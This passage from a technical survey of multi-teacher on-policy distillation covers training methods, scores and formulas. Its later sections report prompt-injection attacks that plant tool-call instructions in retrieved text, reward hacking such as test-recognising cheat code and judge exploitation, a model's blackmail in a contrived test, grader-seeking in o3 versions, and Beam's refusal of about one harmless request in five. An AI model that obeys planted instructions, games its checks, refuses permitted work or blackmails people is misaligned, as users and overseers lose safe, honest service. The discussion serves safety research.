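|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 35.3 | 46.7 | 31% | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 33.0 | 44.4 | 10% | 67% |
| HLE without tools | 26.3 | 26.7 | 11% | 17% |

In office work and web research, the student closed most of the gap to its teacher with the warm-up, but made only a modest gain without it. This helps to explain MiMo's poor result on BrowseComp, where the teacher was also fine-tuned.

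The comparison doesn't show why the warm-up helped. NVIDIA gives no score for a student that had the warm-up but no distillation, so the student may have learned much of the skill directly from the examples. The main recovery rates include that learning, because they are measured from the checkpoint before the warm-up. The scores in the "with warm-up" column are identical to the final model's after two rounds, and NVIDIA doesn't say how many rounds the other runs had.

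*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives some evidence that a warm-up makes the teacher's feedback more useful. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student first learned from 200,000 answers written by a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The two models then agreed more closely from the start of distillation, and the student scored higher throughout training than one without the warm-up. But this student, too, had learned from the examples themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from more useful feedback.

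On HLE the warm-up added 0.4 points, which is within the noise. NVIDIA concludes that the student lacked the teacher's underlying capabilities rather than merely differing in style. The result fits that view, since a light warm-up could hardly have supplied what the teacher learned from 40 billion tokens. But much longer fine-tuning on the same solutions might still have closed the gap.

### Nemotron 3.5 Super: closer teachers and a bounded signal

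For its next model, the 120-billion-parameter Super, NVIDIA branched the teachers from the same reinforcement learning checkpoint that became the student (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October 2026). The agent and reasoning teachers then had only further reinforcement learning. This removes the main source of mismatch in Ultra, where teachers and student had learned from different fine-tuning data.

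Some skills peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, while others improved slowly. NVIDIA therefore split the process into two stages. The first lasted 30 steps and gave most prompts to the agent and reasoning teachers. The second lasted 40 steps and replaced them with chat and vision teachers. In this stage, a frozen copy of the improved student served as the teacher for agent and reasoning prompts, to preserve what the student had learned. The two stages used about 56,000 rollouts in total, compared with about 328,000 to train the reasoning teacher alone.

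The second stage also limited how strongly a teacher could penalise a token. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, had proposed replacing the teacher with a mixture of teacher and current student:

target = α × P + (1 − α) × Q

bounded signal = ln( α × P(y_t) / Q(y_t) + 1 − α )

The ordinary signal has no lower limit, because ln P falls towards minus infinity as the teacher's probability approaches zero. The bounded signal cannot fall below ln(1 − α), which is −0.22 at NVIDIA's chosen α of 0.2. In the earlier attempt at 8 − 2 × 3, the penalty for "subtract" would shrink from −3.40 to −0.21, and the reward for "First" from +0.59 to +0.15. Large rewards shrink proportionally less. For example, a token 150 times as likely under the teacher as under the student would get +3.4 instead of +5.0.

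The loss still reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher, but the student moves towards the teacher in smaller steps. Xie and colleagues show that if every update reached its mixed target exactly, the distance to the teacher would shrink by a fraction α each time. With α at 0.2, about 11 per cent of the original distance would remain after ten updates. Real updates miss their targets, and in the long run the remaining distance can be as large as the typical error divided by α, which is five times the error when α is 0.2. A smaller α therefore makes training steadier but the match less precise.

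The full method of Xie and colleagues beat ordinary distillation by 25.84 points on AIME 2024 in an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The bound may account for only part of that gain, because the method also reuses each batch for several updates and gives tokens some credit for later gaps. NVIDIA reports that the bound stabilised the second stage but doesn't compare scores with and without it. It also doesn't publish recovery rates for Super, so the effect of using closer teachers is unmeasured.

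### Skills outside the distillation prompts

A high recovery rate applies to the kind of task that the teacher trained for and the distillation prompts covered. For example, NVIDIA chose office tasks that resembled those in GDPVal. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examined how a student performs on other tasks.

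The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, and made three mathematics specialists by reinforcement learning on different problem sets. One set, GSM8K, contains only grade-school word problems. They then distilled the specialists, singly and in combinations, into fresh copies of Qwen3-8B. On the easier tests, students of a single specialist reached an average of 97.1 per cent of their teachers' scores. On three harder competition tests, every method left the model worse than the original Qwen3-8B.

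| Training | Average change on harder tests, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one problem set | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | −15.7 |
| Distillation from several specialists | −11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

In the first four rows, the specialists' losses are partly a result of how Wang and colleagues grouped the tests. They classified a test as familiar if all three specialists kept more than 97 per cent of the original model's score on it, and put the rest in the harder group, so a test could enter the harder group only if at least one specialist had got worse at it. The last row is better evidence, because Qwen3-32B was stronger than the student on most of the tests, yet the student still got worse on the harder ones. The length limit may be partly responsible, since most training answers stopped at 8,192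 tokens while the competition tests allowed 32,768.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem of classification. The team trained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then made a teacher by training that model with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Distillation on the same 11-to-14 range recovered 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's improvement there. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, it recovered a smaller share, 76 to 86 per cent, so the student acquired most of the teacher's ability to solve longer problems than it had trained on.

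Broader prompts removed the loss in the Qwen3 experiment. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K prompts with problems from a more varied collection, the student taught by Qwen3-32B beat the original model on all five tests. For the two AIME tests in this comparison, a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is a more lenient measure than the average used before.

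Using a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher on prompts from another domain also helped protect the student's other skills, which is the same idea as NVIDIA's self-teacher. A student of the GSM8K specialist had fallen from 65.8 to 60.8 on AIME 2025. With added coding prompts, scored by the original model, it reached 67.5 and lost only 0.18 points on GSM8K. Scores improved on five of eight tests outside the specialist's range, so the protection was incomplete.

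Combining skills proved harder. Wang and colleagues trained one student with a coding teacher and a teacher for long documents, both larger than the student. The student's score on long documents rose from 40.5 to 53.7, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 92.7 to 96.3. But on questions about long collections of code, which require both skills, the student's score stayed at 44, while the teachers scored 50 and 58. Combining code with tool use worked somewhat better: the student's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 6.6 to 8.1, compared with the teacher's 9.8. Across three such combinations, the students scored 24 per cent below the best teacher on the combined tasks, and models trained with mixed reinforcement learning scored 26 per cent below.

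Distillation's small advantage over mixed reinforcement learning doesn't hold everywhere. In a toy arithmetic task, a three-layer network learned two operations separately and then had to apply one after the other. Mixed reinforcement learning reached 93 and 90 per cent on the two possible orders, while distillation from two specialists reached 78 and 74 per cent. Each specialist alone scored only 1 or 2 per cent, so the distilled student learned to combine the operations even though neither teacher could.

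Most of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and a far narrower range of prompts than a commercial pipeline would use. Wang and colleagues also did a limited run with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found no reason to think the problem becomes minor at that size.

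## Domain-normalised distillation: balancing teachers of unequal influence

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that three specialist teachers gave a student no advantage over one, although learning from several should improve its overall performance. Li and colleagues suggest that one teacher's feedback was so strong that it outweighed the others'. Xiaomi and NVIDIA did not compare several teachers with one; they compared their students only with the starting model and the best teacher for each test.

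### Three teachers against one

The experiment used Qwen3.5 models with 9, 4 and 2 billion parameters. At each size, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of the model as teachers, one each in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and used a fourth copy as the student. The student trained for 80 updates on 2,700 prompts, 900 from each domain. Two public tests measured each skill: AIME 2025 and 2026 for mathematics, two versions of LiveCodeBench for coding, and IFEval and IFBench for instruction following. The table gives the average over the six tests.

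| | 9 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Distillation from the best single specialist | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Three specialists, probabilities averaged | 58.0 | 49.6 | 26.9 |
| Three specialists, routed by domain | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Three specialists, domain-normalised | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
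| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |
| Each specialist in its own domain | 61.8 | 54.1 | 32.1 |

The coding specialist was the best single teacher at every size, even though it also had to score the mathematics and instruction-following answers. The student with ordinary routing scored about the same as the coding specialist's student at the two larger sizes and 2.2 points lower at the smallest. The comparison slightly favours the single teacher, because the team chose the best of three students by their scores on these same tests.

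Mathematics was the clearest failure. At 9 billion parameters, the mathematics specialist had gained 4.5 points on AIME, and a student taught by it alone gained 4.1. A student taught by all three specialists scored 0.9 points lower than before distillation. A student could therefore learn the mathematics specialist's skill, but failed to when the other two teachers were added.

### How one domain came to dominate

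Routing decides which specialist scores an answer, but how strongly that specialist's feedback moves the student's weights depends on the size of the teacher signal. Li and colleagues measured the spread (standard deviation) of the signal in each domain and compared it with the spread over all tokens in the batch. They also calculated each domain's gradient, the change it would make to the shared weights. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter student at the start of training.

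| | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to the whole batch | 0.50 | 1.23 | 2.93 |
| Length of the gradient | 3.6 | 10.6 | 51.7 |
| Share of the combined update | 1% | 5% | 94% |

Instruction-following answers are short and supplied only about 1 per cent of the tokens. Part of their influence comes from the loss, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. But weighting every token equally would still leave instruction following with 88 per cent of the update, so the equal weighting of answers isn't the main cause.

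The dominant feedback, from instruction following, was also inconsistent, and a few very short answers supplied most of the gradient. When the researchers split each domain's prompts in half, the two halves gave similar gradients in mathematics and coding (cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.88) but less similar ones in instruction following (0.41). After 80 updates with ordinary routing, the similarity in instruction following had fallen to −0.07, so the two halves were pushing the weights in unrelated directions.

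### Rescaling each domain's feedback

The remedy keeps the routing and multiplies every teacher signal in domain d by a weight:

w_d = σ_all / σ_d, limited to between 0.25 and 4

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the teacher signal over the domain's tokens, and σ_all is the standard deviation over all tokens in the batch. The training program recalculates both for every batch. The weight is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the teacher signal. The method needs no extra computation from the teachers.

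Suppose a batch contains only mathematics and instruction following. Mathematics supplies 99 per cent of the tokens, and its signals have a standard deviation of 0.3. Instruction following supplies 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3. If both averages are zero, then

σ_all = √(0.99 × 0.3² + 0.01 × 3²) = 0.42

| | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Spread before | 0.30 | 3.00 |
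| σ_all / σ_d | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Weight after the limits | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Spread after | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Instruction-following signals were ten times as spread out as mathematics signals and are now less than twice as spread out. The two don't become equal because the instruction-following weight can't fall below its lower limit. In the real runs, the weight was also at this limit, 0.25, in most batches.

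Normalisation raised the six-test average by 1.2, 2.2 and 2.4 points over ordinary routing, from the largest model to the smallest. Repeat runs with two other random seeds gave similar gains. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where scores rose by almost 4 points at each size. The normalised student beat the best single-teacher student at the two larger sizes, but its lead at 2 billion parameters was only 0.1 points.

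### What the fixed weights imply

The formula both raises the weight of mathematics and lowers that of instruction following, so the gain could come from either change. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by training students with fixed domain weights. The table shows gains over ordinary routing.

| Weights | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doubled | +1.20 | +0.27 |
| Instruction following cut to a quarter | +1.79 | +2.19 |
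| Both changes | +2.86 | +2.27 |
| Recalculated for every batch | +2.24 | +2.36 |

Most of the improvement came from cutting the influence of instruction following. This raised the mathematics scores by about 3 points even though the mathematics feedback stayed the same, which is good evidence that instruction following had been interfering with learning mathematics. The interference probably arose because the training program scales down any combined gradient above a fixed length, so one very large component shrinks the contribution of the others.

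The fixed weights also show that the formula isn't essential. A developer who knows which domain has too much influence can lower its weight by hand and get much the same result, although the team chose the fixed values in the third row after looking at what the formula had produced. Measuring the spread saves the developer from having to search for the weights.

Normalisation didn't help everywhere. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, ordinary routing already transferred mathematics well, and the two methods scored 49.39 and 49.41. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later found that normalisation could do harm. Its six specialists had been through extensive fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and its own method weighted them equally. Switching to spread-based weights lowered the recovery rate from 91.3 to 78.8 per cent. The weights were applied to a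 different loss, so this isn't an exact test of the original method. But the result points to an ambiguity, because a wide spread can come from noisy feedback or from a specialist that has a lot to teach, and the formula gives less weight in both cases.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) does nearly the reverse. It balances the number of tokens from each domain, then gives more weight to domains where the average gap between teacher and student is larger. According to Li and colleagues, its developers found that favouring small gaps instead made training unstable. Li and colleagues did not have this problem, perhaps because they used the spread instead of the average and kept the weights within narrower limits.

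### Domains that converge at different speeds

Another possible cause is the number of prompts from each domain. NVIDIA found with Nemotron 3.5 Super that skills peak at different times, so a fixed mixture of prompts uses rollouts on domains where the model has little left to improve.

*D³-MOPD* (2026) adjusts the mixture automatically during training. A separate program tracks the reverse KL in each domain and estimates how much of the gap remains and how fast it is closing. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it multiplies these two estimates and applies a softmax to set each domain's share of the prompts, with a minimum share for every domain. A domain gets fewer prompts when its gap has nearly closed or when a large gap has stopped shrinking.

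With four specialists and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 student, this scheduling closed 97 per cent of the average gap, compared with 63 per cent for a fixed mixture. It also reached the same peak performance with about a third of the rollouts. When Liang and colleagues tested the mechanism on their own specialists, it raised recovery from 30.0 to 65.9 per cent.

The weakness of this approach is that it treats a falling KL as progress. Liang and colleagues compared training on random prompts with training on prompts that a specialist could solve and the student could not. The student trained on random prompts agreed more closely with its teachers, but its recovery rate was 13.9 percentage points lower. The student probably agreed with its teachers on most of the random prompts before training, so it had little to learn from those prompts.

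### When the matched teacher is wrong

A specialist teacher doesn't answer every question in its own subject correctly. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in chemistry, physics and materials science and checked their answers to the student's training questions. The specialist in the question's subject was right 52.9 per cent of the time, while at least one of the three was right 65.7 per cent of the time. Some of the difference must be luck, because the questions were multiple-choice and three teachers have more chances to guess correctly than one.

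Their method lets a teacher help with a question only if it answered that question correctly before training. When the student gets the question wrong, the qualified teachers write criticisms of its answer. A slowly updated copy of the student receives these criticisms, along with a correct attempt by the student if there is one, and serves as the token-level teacher. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy in the weakest subject rose by 14.79 points and the average by 4.64. The smaller Qwen3 models became more balanced but no better on average, and Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit. The method needs questions with checkable answers, and it discards any useful feedback on individual steps from teachers that got the final answer wrong.

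*MOPD-Router* needs neither labels nor correct answers, because every teacher scores every token. For each teacher, it compares two directions over the student's 16 most likely tokens:

what the teacher learned = ln P(v) − ln R(v)

what the teacher would change = ln P(v) − ln Q(v)

R is the model from which the specialists were trained. If the two directions broadly agree, the correction probably reflects the teacher's speciality, so the method keeps that teacher for the token. Otherwise it ignores the teacher. On prompts with domain labels, the method beat ordinary routing by 3.95 points without using the labels. It takes more compute, since R and all the teachers have to process every answer.

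Other evidence suggests that better routing matters mainly when labels are missing or a prompt needs several skills. Li and colleagues found that neither averaging the teachers nor choosing one for each answer helped consistently. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) weighted the teachers at each token by how far each had moved from the common starting model. On labelled prompts, their student averaged 30.0, against 30.2 with ordinary routing. On a set of mostly two-skill prompts, it reached 30.4, against 27.7 with averaged teachers.

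### When one teacher's updates harm another's skill

Two teachers can each be right and still pull the shared weights in opposite directions. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that one student could learn mathematics and coding together without much trouble, but that adding either to medicine lowered the medical scores. These are the results for a Qwen3-4B student with mathematics and medical teachers.

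| | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 15.4 | 41.0 |
| Two students with one teacher each | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| One student, ordinary routing | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| One student, cross-teacher guarding | 47.6 | 48.2 |

With ordinary routing, the student ended up worse at medicine than before training, even though one of its teachers was a medical specialist. To address this, Tian and colleagues use cross-teacher guarding, in which the medical teacher also scores the mathematics answers and the mathematics teacher also scores the medical ones. The method strengthens the matched teacher's feedback on a token if both teachers would move the token's probability in the same direction from the starting model, and weakens that feedback if they disagree.

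The method then compares the gradients that the two teachers would produce from the same answers. Suppose the mathematics gradient is (3, −1) and the medical gradient is (0, 1). The second component of the mathematics gradient points in the opposite direction to the medical gradient, and removing it leaves (3, 0). The method removes only part of the conflicting component when removing all of it would shorten the gradient too much, since two strongly opposed teachers could otherwise leave the student with almost nothing to learn.

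The conflict may have come from the medical teacher's origin rather than its subject. The mathematics and coding teachers came from Qwen3-4B, as did the student, but the medical teacher was a separately developed model based on Qwen3-8B. A medical specialist trained from the student's own starting point might have caused less damage.

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B model for role-play, which lowered its average on general tests from 53.4 to 30.9. They then used the original model as a teacher to restore general abilities and the role-play model as a teacher to preserve the new skill. The two teachers' gradients mostly opposed each other. Ordinary distillation reached 43.8 on general tests and 42.9 on role-play. The new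 method reached 49.1 and 45.0 by making three updates towards the general teacher for every one towards the role-play teacher, and by concentrating on the answers with the largest gaps.

Part of the gain may come from changing the balance between the teachers, as in the fixed-weight experiments of Li and colleagues, rather than from alternating between them. For small steps, alternating between two directions ends in nearly the same place as moving along their sum. But the schedule also gives the general teacher more updates, and the method can multiply that teacher's signal, typically by 2.

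### Why larger projects report better results

With ordinary routing, the students in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* closed only 28 to 41 per cent of the average gap to the specialists. Ma and colleagues reported 94 per cent with three specialists in similar domains, and MiMo's student nearly matched or exceeded its reinforcement-learning teachers.

Model size can't fully explain this. Sun and colleagues used the same six tests and a student with only 3 billion parameters, and ordinary routing closed 94 per cent of the gap. Their student averaged 30.2, compared with 27.8 for the best student trained by a single specialist. It matched its mathematics teacher even though more than half of the prompts were for instruction following.

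Short training is a better explanation. Li and colleagues' students wrote about 41,000 answers in 80 updates, less than half the roughly 100,000 rollouts in Ma and colleagues' experiment. When Li and colleagues doubled the training, the 9-billion-parameter student with ordinary routing overtook the coding specialist's student by 1.2 points. So at that size, the finding that three teachers are no better than one doesn't hold with longer training, though normalisation still scored higher. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers also used a learning rate ten times higher, which may help explain why it did so well in this experiment but worse than distillation in Ma and colleagues'.

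The loss also differs, because Ma and colleagues cap the teacher signal and Li and colleagues' baseline does not. A cap would limit the effect of the few extreme instruction-following tokens that seem to have caused much of the imbalance.

Another explanation, from Liang and colleagues, is that distillation becomes hard when the specialists have moved far from the student. Ordinary distillation recovered only 30.0 per cent on their heavily fine-tuned specialists. This explanation fits NVIDIA's trouble with teachers that had their own fine-tuning data, but not the results of Li and colleagues, whose teachers were specialised using only reinforcement learning. Task arithmetic also worked well on those teachers, which suggests they had stayed close together.

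The baselines in these studies may also be weaker than what developers use. Liang and colleagues' version of ordinary distillation averages the loss over all tokens, so long answers dominate, and it has no frozen copy of the student to preserve existing skills. Returning to the token average in their full method lowered recovery by 30.6 percentage points, and removing the frozen copy lowered it by 30.5. Xiaomi, however, already gives every answer equal weight, and NVIDIA uses a frozen copy as a teacher.

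## Nemotron 3 Ultra and Beam: teachers trained for safety

Developers can distil safe behaviour from a teacher, just as they distil skill in mathematics or coding. Xiaomi included a safety specialist among MiMo-V2-Flash's teachers, and NVIDIA later gave Nemotron 3 Ultra a teacher that resists malicious instructions hidden in documents. The American company Reflection released Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. Beam had only two teachers, one for reasoning and agent work and one for safety and conversation.

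### Nemotron's agentic safety teacher

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in records or web pages to make an agent that reads them do something the user never asked for. NVIDIA trained its agentic safety teacher on realistic business tasks. The user makes a harmless request, the agent has to look something up, and the retrieved text contains an instruction to use a second, sensitive tool that the task doesn't require. NVIDIA kept only attacks that had worked on Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model.

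A fixed program grades the result, and the agent passes if it does not call the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's arguments. This check is hard to fool with clever wording, but an agent that did nothing would also pass. NVIDIA says the teacher also learns to complete the user's task, but doesn't explain how it graded that part.

During distillation, the most useful feedback comes where the student chooses a tool. Suppose that after reading the planted text, the student assigns a probability of 0.70 to the user's tool and 0.30 to the attacker's, while the teacher assigns 0.98 and 0.02. The teacher signal is −2.71 if the student picks the attacker's tool and +0.34 if it picks the user's. The student doesn't learn to write malicious instructions, because the loss excludes tool output.

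As with the reasoning methods that Ultra rarely chose, the correction becomes weak once failures are rare. If the student obeys a planted instruction one time in a thousand and the teacher one time in a hundred thousand, the signal for obeying is −4.6, but the student rarely obeys during training, so on average this failure adds only 0.005 to the reverse KL at that position. A student can therefore match its teacher almost perfectly by this measure and still fail a hundred times as often, which matters for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day.

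NVIDIA compared the student with its teachers on eleven tests, but none of them covered prompt injection, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this resistance the student acquired. The resistance may have transferred well, because NVIDIA lists choosing tools and declining to answer among the behaviours that distil well. The high recovery rate on OmniScience is consistent with this, since NVIDIA had rewarded the teacher for that test for abstaining when uncertain.

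Even a good final score on prompt injection would not show how much the teacher contributed. Before distillation, Ultra had already trained on about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages, and the mixed reinforcement learning stage included safety tasks.

### Beam's alignment expert

Beam's two teachers, an alignment expert and an agentic expert, started from the same checkpoint. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection gave the alignment expert a ranked set of principles. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no user or developer instruction may override them. Accuracy and instruction following come second, and helpfulness is the default when nothing else applies. The alignment expert shared more than half of its fine-tuning examples with the agentic expert, which made the later distillation converge faster. Safety demonstrations made up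 1.6 per cent of the alignment expert's examples, and reinforcement learning on safety followed the fine-tuning.

The alignment expert also learned when not to answer factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Of the test questions on which the model abstained at low reasoning effort, it answered 41 per cent wrongly at high effort before this training and 12 per cent afterwards.

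Before starting on-policy distillation, Reflection fine-tuned the student on both experts' training data and on answers sampled from the experts. During distillation, the alignment expert scored the student's answers to all the safety, conversation and factual-abstention prompts, while the agentic expert scored its answers in mathematics, science, coding and search. For instruction following and long documents, the training program picked one of the two experts at random for each rollout.

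Random routing would be a poor choice for safety. If the alignment expert refused a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time and the agentic expert 20 per cent, the ideal student under equal routing would refuse 69 per cent of the time. Sending every safety prompt to one teacher avoids this compromise, but then a flaw in that teacher, or an attacker's interference with it, affects all of the student's safety feedback.

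The table shows nine of the fifteen tests on which Reflection compared the merged student with its teachers. A dash means Reflection gives no score.

| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
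| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| HLE without tools (expert questions) | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong answers) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student beat the better expert on eleven of the fifteen tests, and its largest loss was 3.2 points, on DeepSWE. Adding an alignment teacher therefore didn't cause a broad loss of capability. The comparison leaves out the student's scores before distillation, so it doesn't give recovery rates.

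AA-Omniscience is the closest of these tests to safety, because a model does well on it partly by declining to answer when it is unsure. The experts' scores were far apart, with a midpoint of about 5, but the student scored slightly higher than the alignment expert.

Reflection analyses the transfer of safety separately from this comparison. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Failing to comply with almost one harmless request in five is a considerable drawback. Tests of this kind often use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the model may fail less often in ordinary use. These figures combine the effects of fine-tuning, the alignment expert and the merger, and don't show how much each contributed.

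### Safety outside the safety prompts

The alignment expert scores only the prompts routed to it. On a coding prompt, the agentic expert scores the student, even if the task contains a harmful request or a planted instruction. If that expert would carry on with the task, its feedback rewards the student for doing the same. The student can still behave safely on coding prompts if it generalises from the safety prompts. Shared weights make this possible, but the loss doesn't require it.

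Reflection looked for a related problem it calls "split-braining", in which a merged student imitates one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt, instead of combining their abilities. Reflection placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant drop in reasoning performance.

This is reassuring about capability, but safety depends more on the opposite case, in which a coding or reasoning prompt calls for the alignment expert's behaviour. While building the test, Reflection found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to show behaviour associated with the alignment expert. It concluded that some features tied to the agentic expert's prompts were "relatively deeply ingrained". A model could miss a harmful detail in a long coding task just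 as easily, although ignoring a formatting request is very different from ignoring a safety rule.

Behaviour can also spread between domains unintentionally. The alignment expert trained on customer-service tasks that required it to ask the user for missing information, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection had to add penalties to stop this. Safe behaviour might spread in the same way, but not necessarily to the right domains.

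A developer could instead plant instructions in coding tasks and send those tasks to the safety teacher. That teacher would also score every token of the code, so it would need to code well. For some tool-use tasks, Reflection sent 60% of the rollouts to the agentic expert and 40% to the alignment expert because the work needed both sets of skills.

### Reward hacking in specialists

Reinforcement learning can teach a specialist to get a high reward without doing the task as intended, a problem called reward hacking. NVIDIA's software-engineering teacher, for example, was rewarded when its repair passed hidden tests, so it could have got the reward by finding the official solution. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from each project's version history and blocked commands that could download them, much as Xiaomi repaired its own coding environments.

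A reward model judges chat answers, since chat has no hidden tests. NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in this judge, especially when the judge was smaller than the model it was grading, so it built a stronger reward model from Ultra. Reflection had similar trouble with Beam's alignment expert. In the first version of its helpfulness training, conversation scores peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. The scores kept rising only after Reflection strengthened the judge and fixed several exploits.

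The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives an equation, inspired by population genetics, for how quickly such habits spread:

change in log-odds per step ≈ 2 × c × g × π × (1 − π)

π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, g is its reward advantage over the alternatives in standard deviations, and c is a constant for the training recipe. The log-odds are the logarithm of π / (1 − π). A habit with no reward advantage stays as common as it was after fine-tuning. A habit with a positive advantage spreads slowly at first, because its growth rate is proportional to π × (1 − π), which is about 0.01 when the habit appears in 1 per cent of rollouts and 0.25 when it appears in half. Using measurements from before training, Reflection could predict whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and it changed some rewards accordingly.

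### How a student could inherit a hack

A hack that gets past these precautions could pass to the student, like the search for official bug fixes that Xiaomi guarded against. Suppose a coding specialist has learned to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Where such code would begin, the specialist gives it a probability of 0.40 and the student gives it 0.05. The loss does not distinguish this cheat from a useful programming technique, so the teacher signal of +2.08 makes the student more likely to cheat.

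The student must sometimes begin the hack itself, which is likely if it shares an ancestor with the specialist. Shared ancestry, which helps students learn useful skills, would then also help them learn unwanted behaviour.

This is an inference from the loss, not a measured result. A direct test would be to distil a specialist with a known hack and count how often the student uses it.

Reflection used no outcome reward when it merged Beam's teachers, so no grader could penalise a bad habit at that stage. Adding the specialist's original grader would reinforce the hack again, because the hack became common by passing that grader's check. A useful safeguard needs a check that the specialist has not learned to beat. While training Beam on office work, Reflection used a second judge that examined how the model had earned its score and gave zero for shortcuts. A developer could also run a judge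 like this on the student's rollouts, though it would use some of the compute that distillation without rewards saves.

The closest evidence on inherited habits comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It was sometimes confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. By comparing its training with that of the open model Olmo, they traced both habits largely to the teacher that wrote the training answers. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the habits, but deleting those prompts did not. The remaining data must still have been enough to pass the habits on, and the new teacher's answers counteracted them.

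Engels and Nanda conclude that filtering is an unreliable way to remove a behaviour, but that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it. This is encouraging for teachers trained for safety, but worrying because specialists could also pass on their reward hacks. However, neither habit they studied was a reward hack, and the student learned from the teacher's finished answers. On-policy distillation has no teacher-written answers to filter, so a developer would have to screen the student's rollouts or correct the specialist.

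### Varied training and reward-seeking

Separate training might also change which bad habits a specialist learns. A 2026 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al.), introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what the grader will reward.

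For example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 rollouts. If all of them are coding tasks, any of them can reinforce both a coding trick and a general habit of reasoning about the grader. If they are spread evenly over ten domains, only 1,000 can reinforce the coding trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce the general habit. This assumes that reinforcing the general habit in one domain also makes it more common in the others.

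An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The rarer it is initially, the more variety this takes, roughly following a power law.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions followed the grader more. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The effect may depend on the model or on the details of its training.

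The prediction suggests that narrow specialists may have an advantage as teachers in multi-teacher distillation. They should be more prone to local tricks, such as searching for the official bug fix, and less prone to general reward-seeking. Developers can anticipate and block local tricks more easily. But the specialists in these two pipelines are not very narrow. NVIDIA trained several of Ultra's teachers from a checkpoint that had already been through mixed reinforcement learning, and Beam's agentic expert covered software, mathematics, science, web search and office work.

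The framework also describes selection by rewards, but a student that learns only from its teachers' probabilities receives no rewards. It could learn a different local trick from each of ten specialists without any pressure to become a general reward seeker, or it might generalise from those tricks to a broader habit of gaming its tasks. The framework's prediction about varied training doesn't establish which is more likely.

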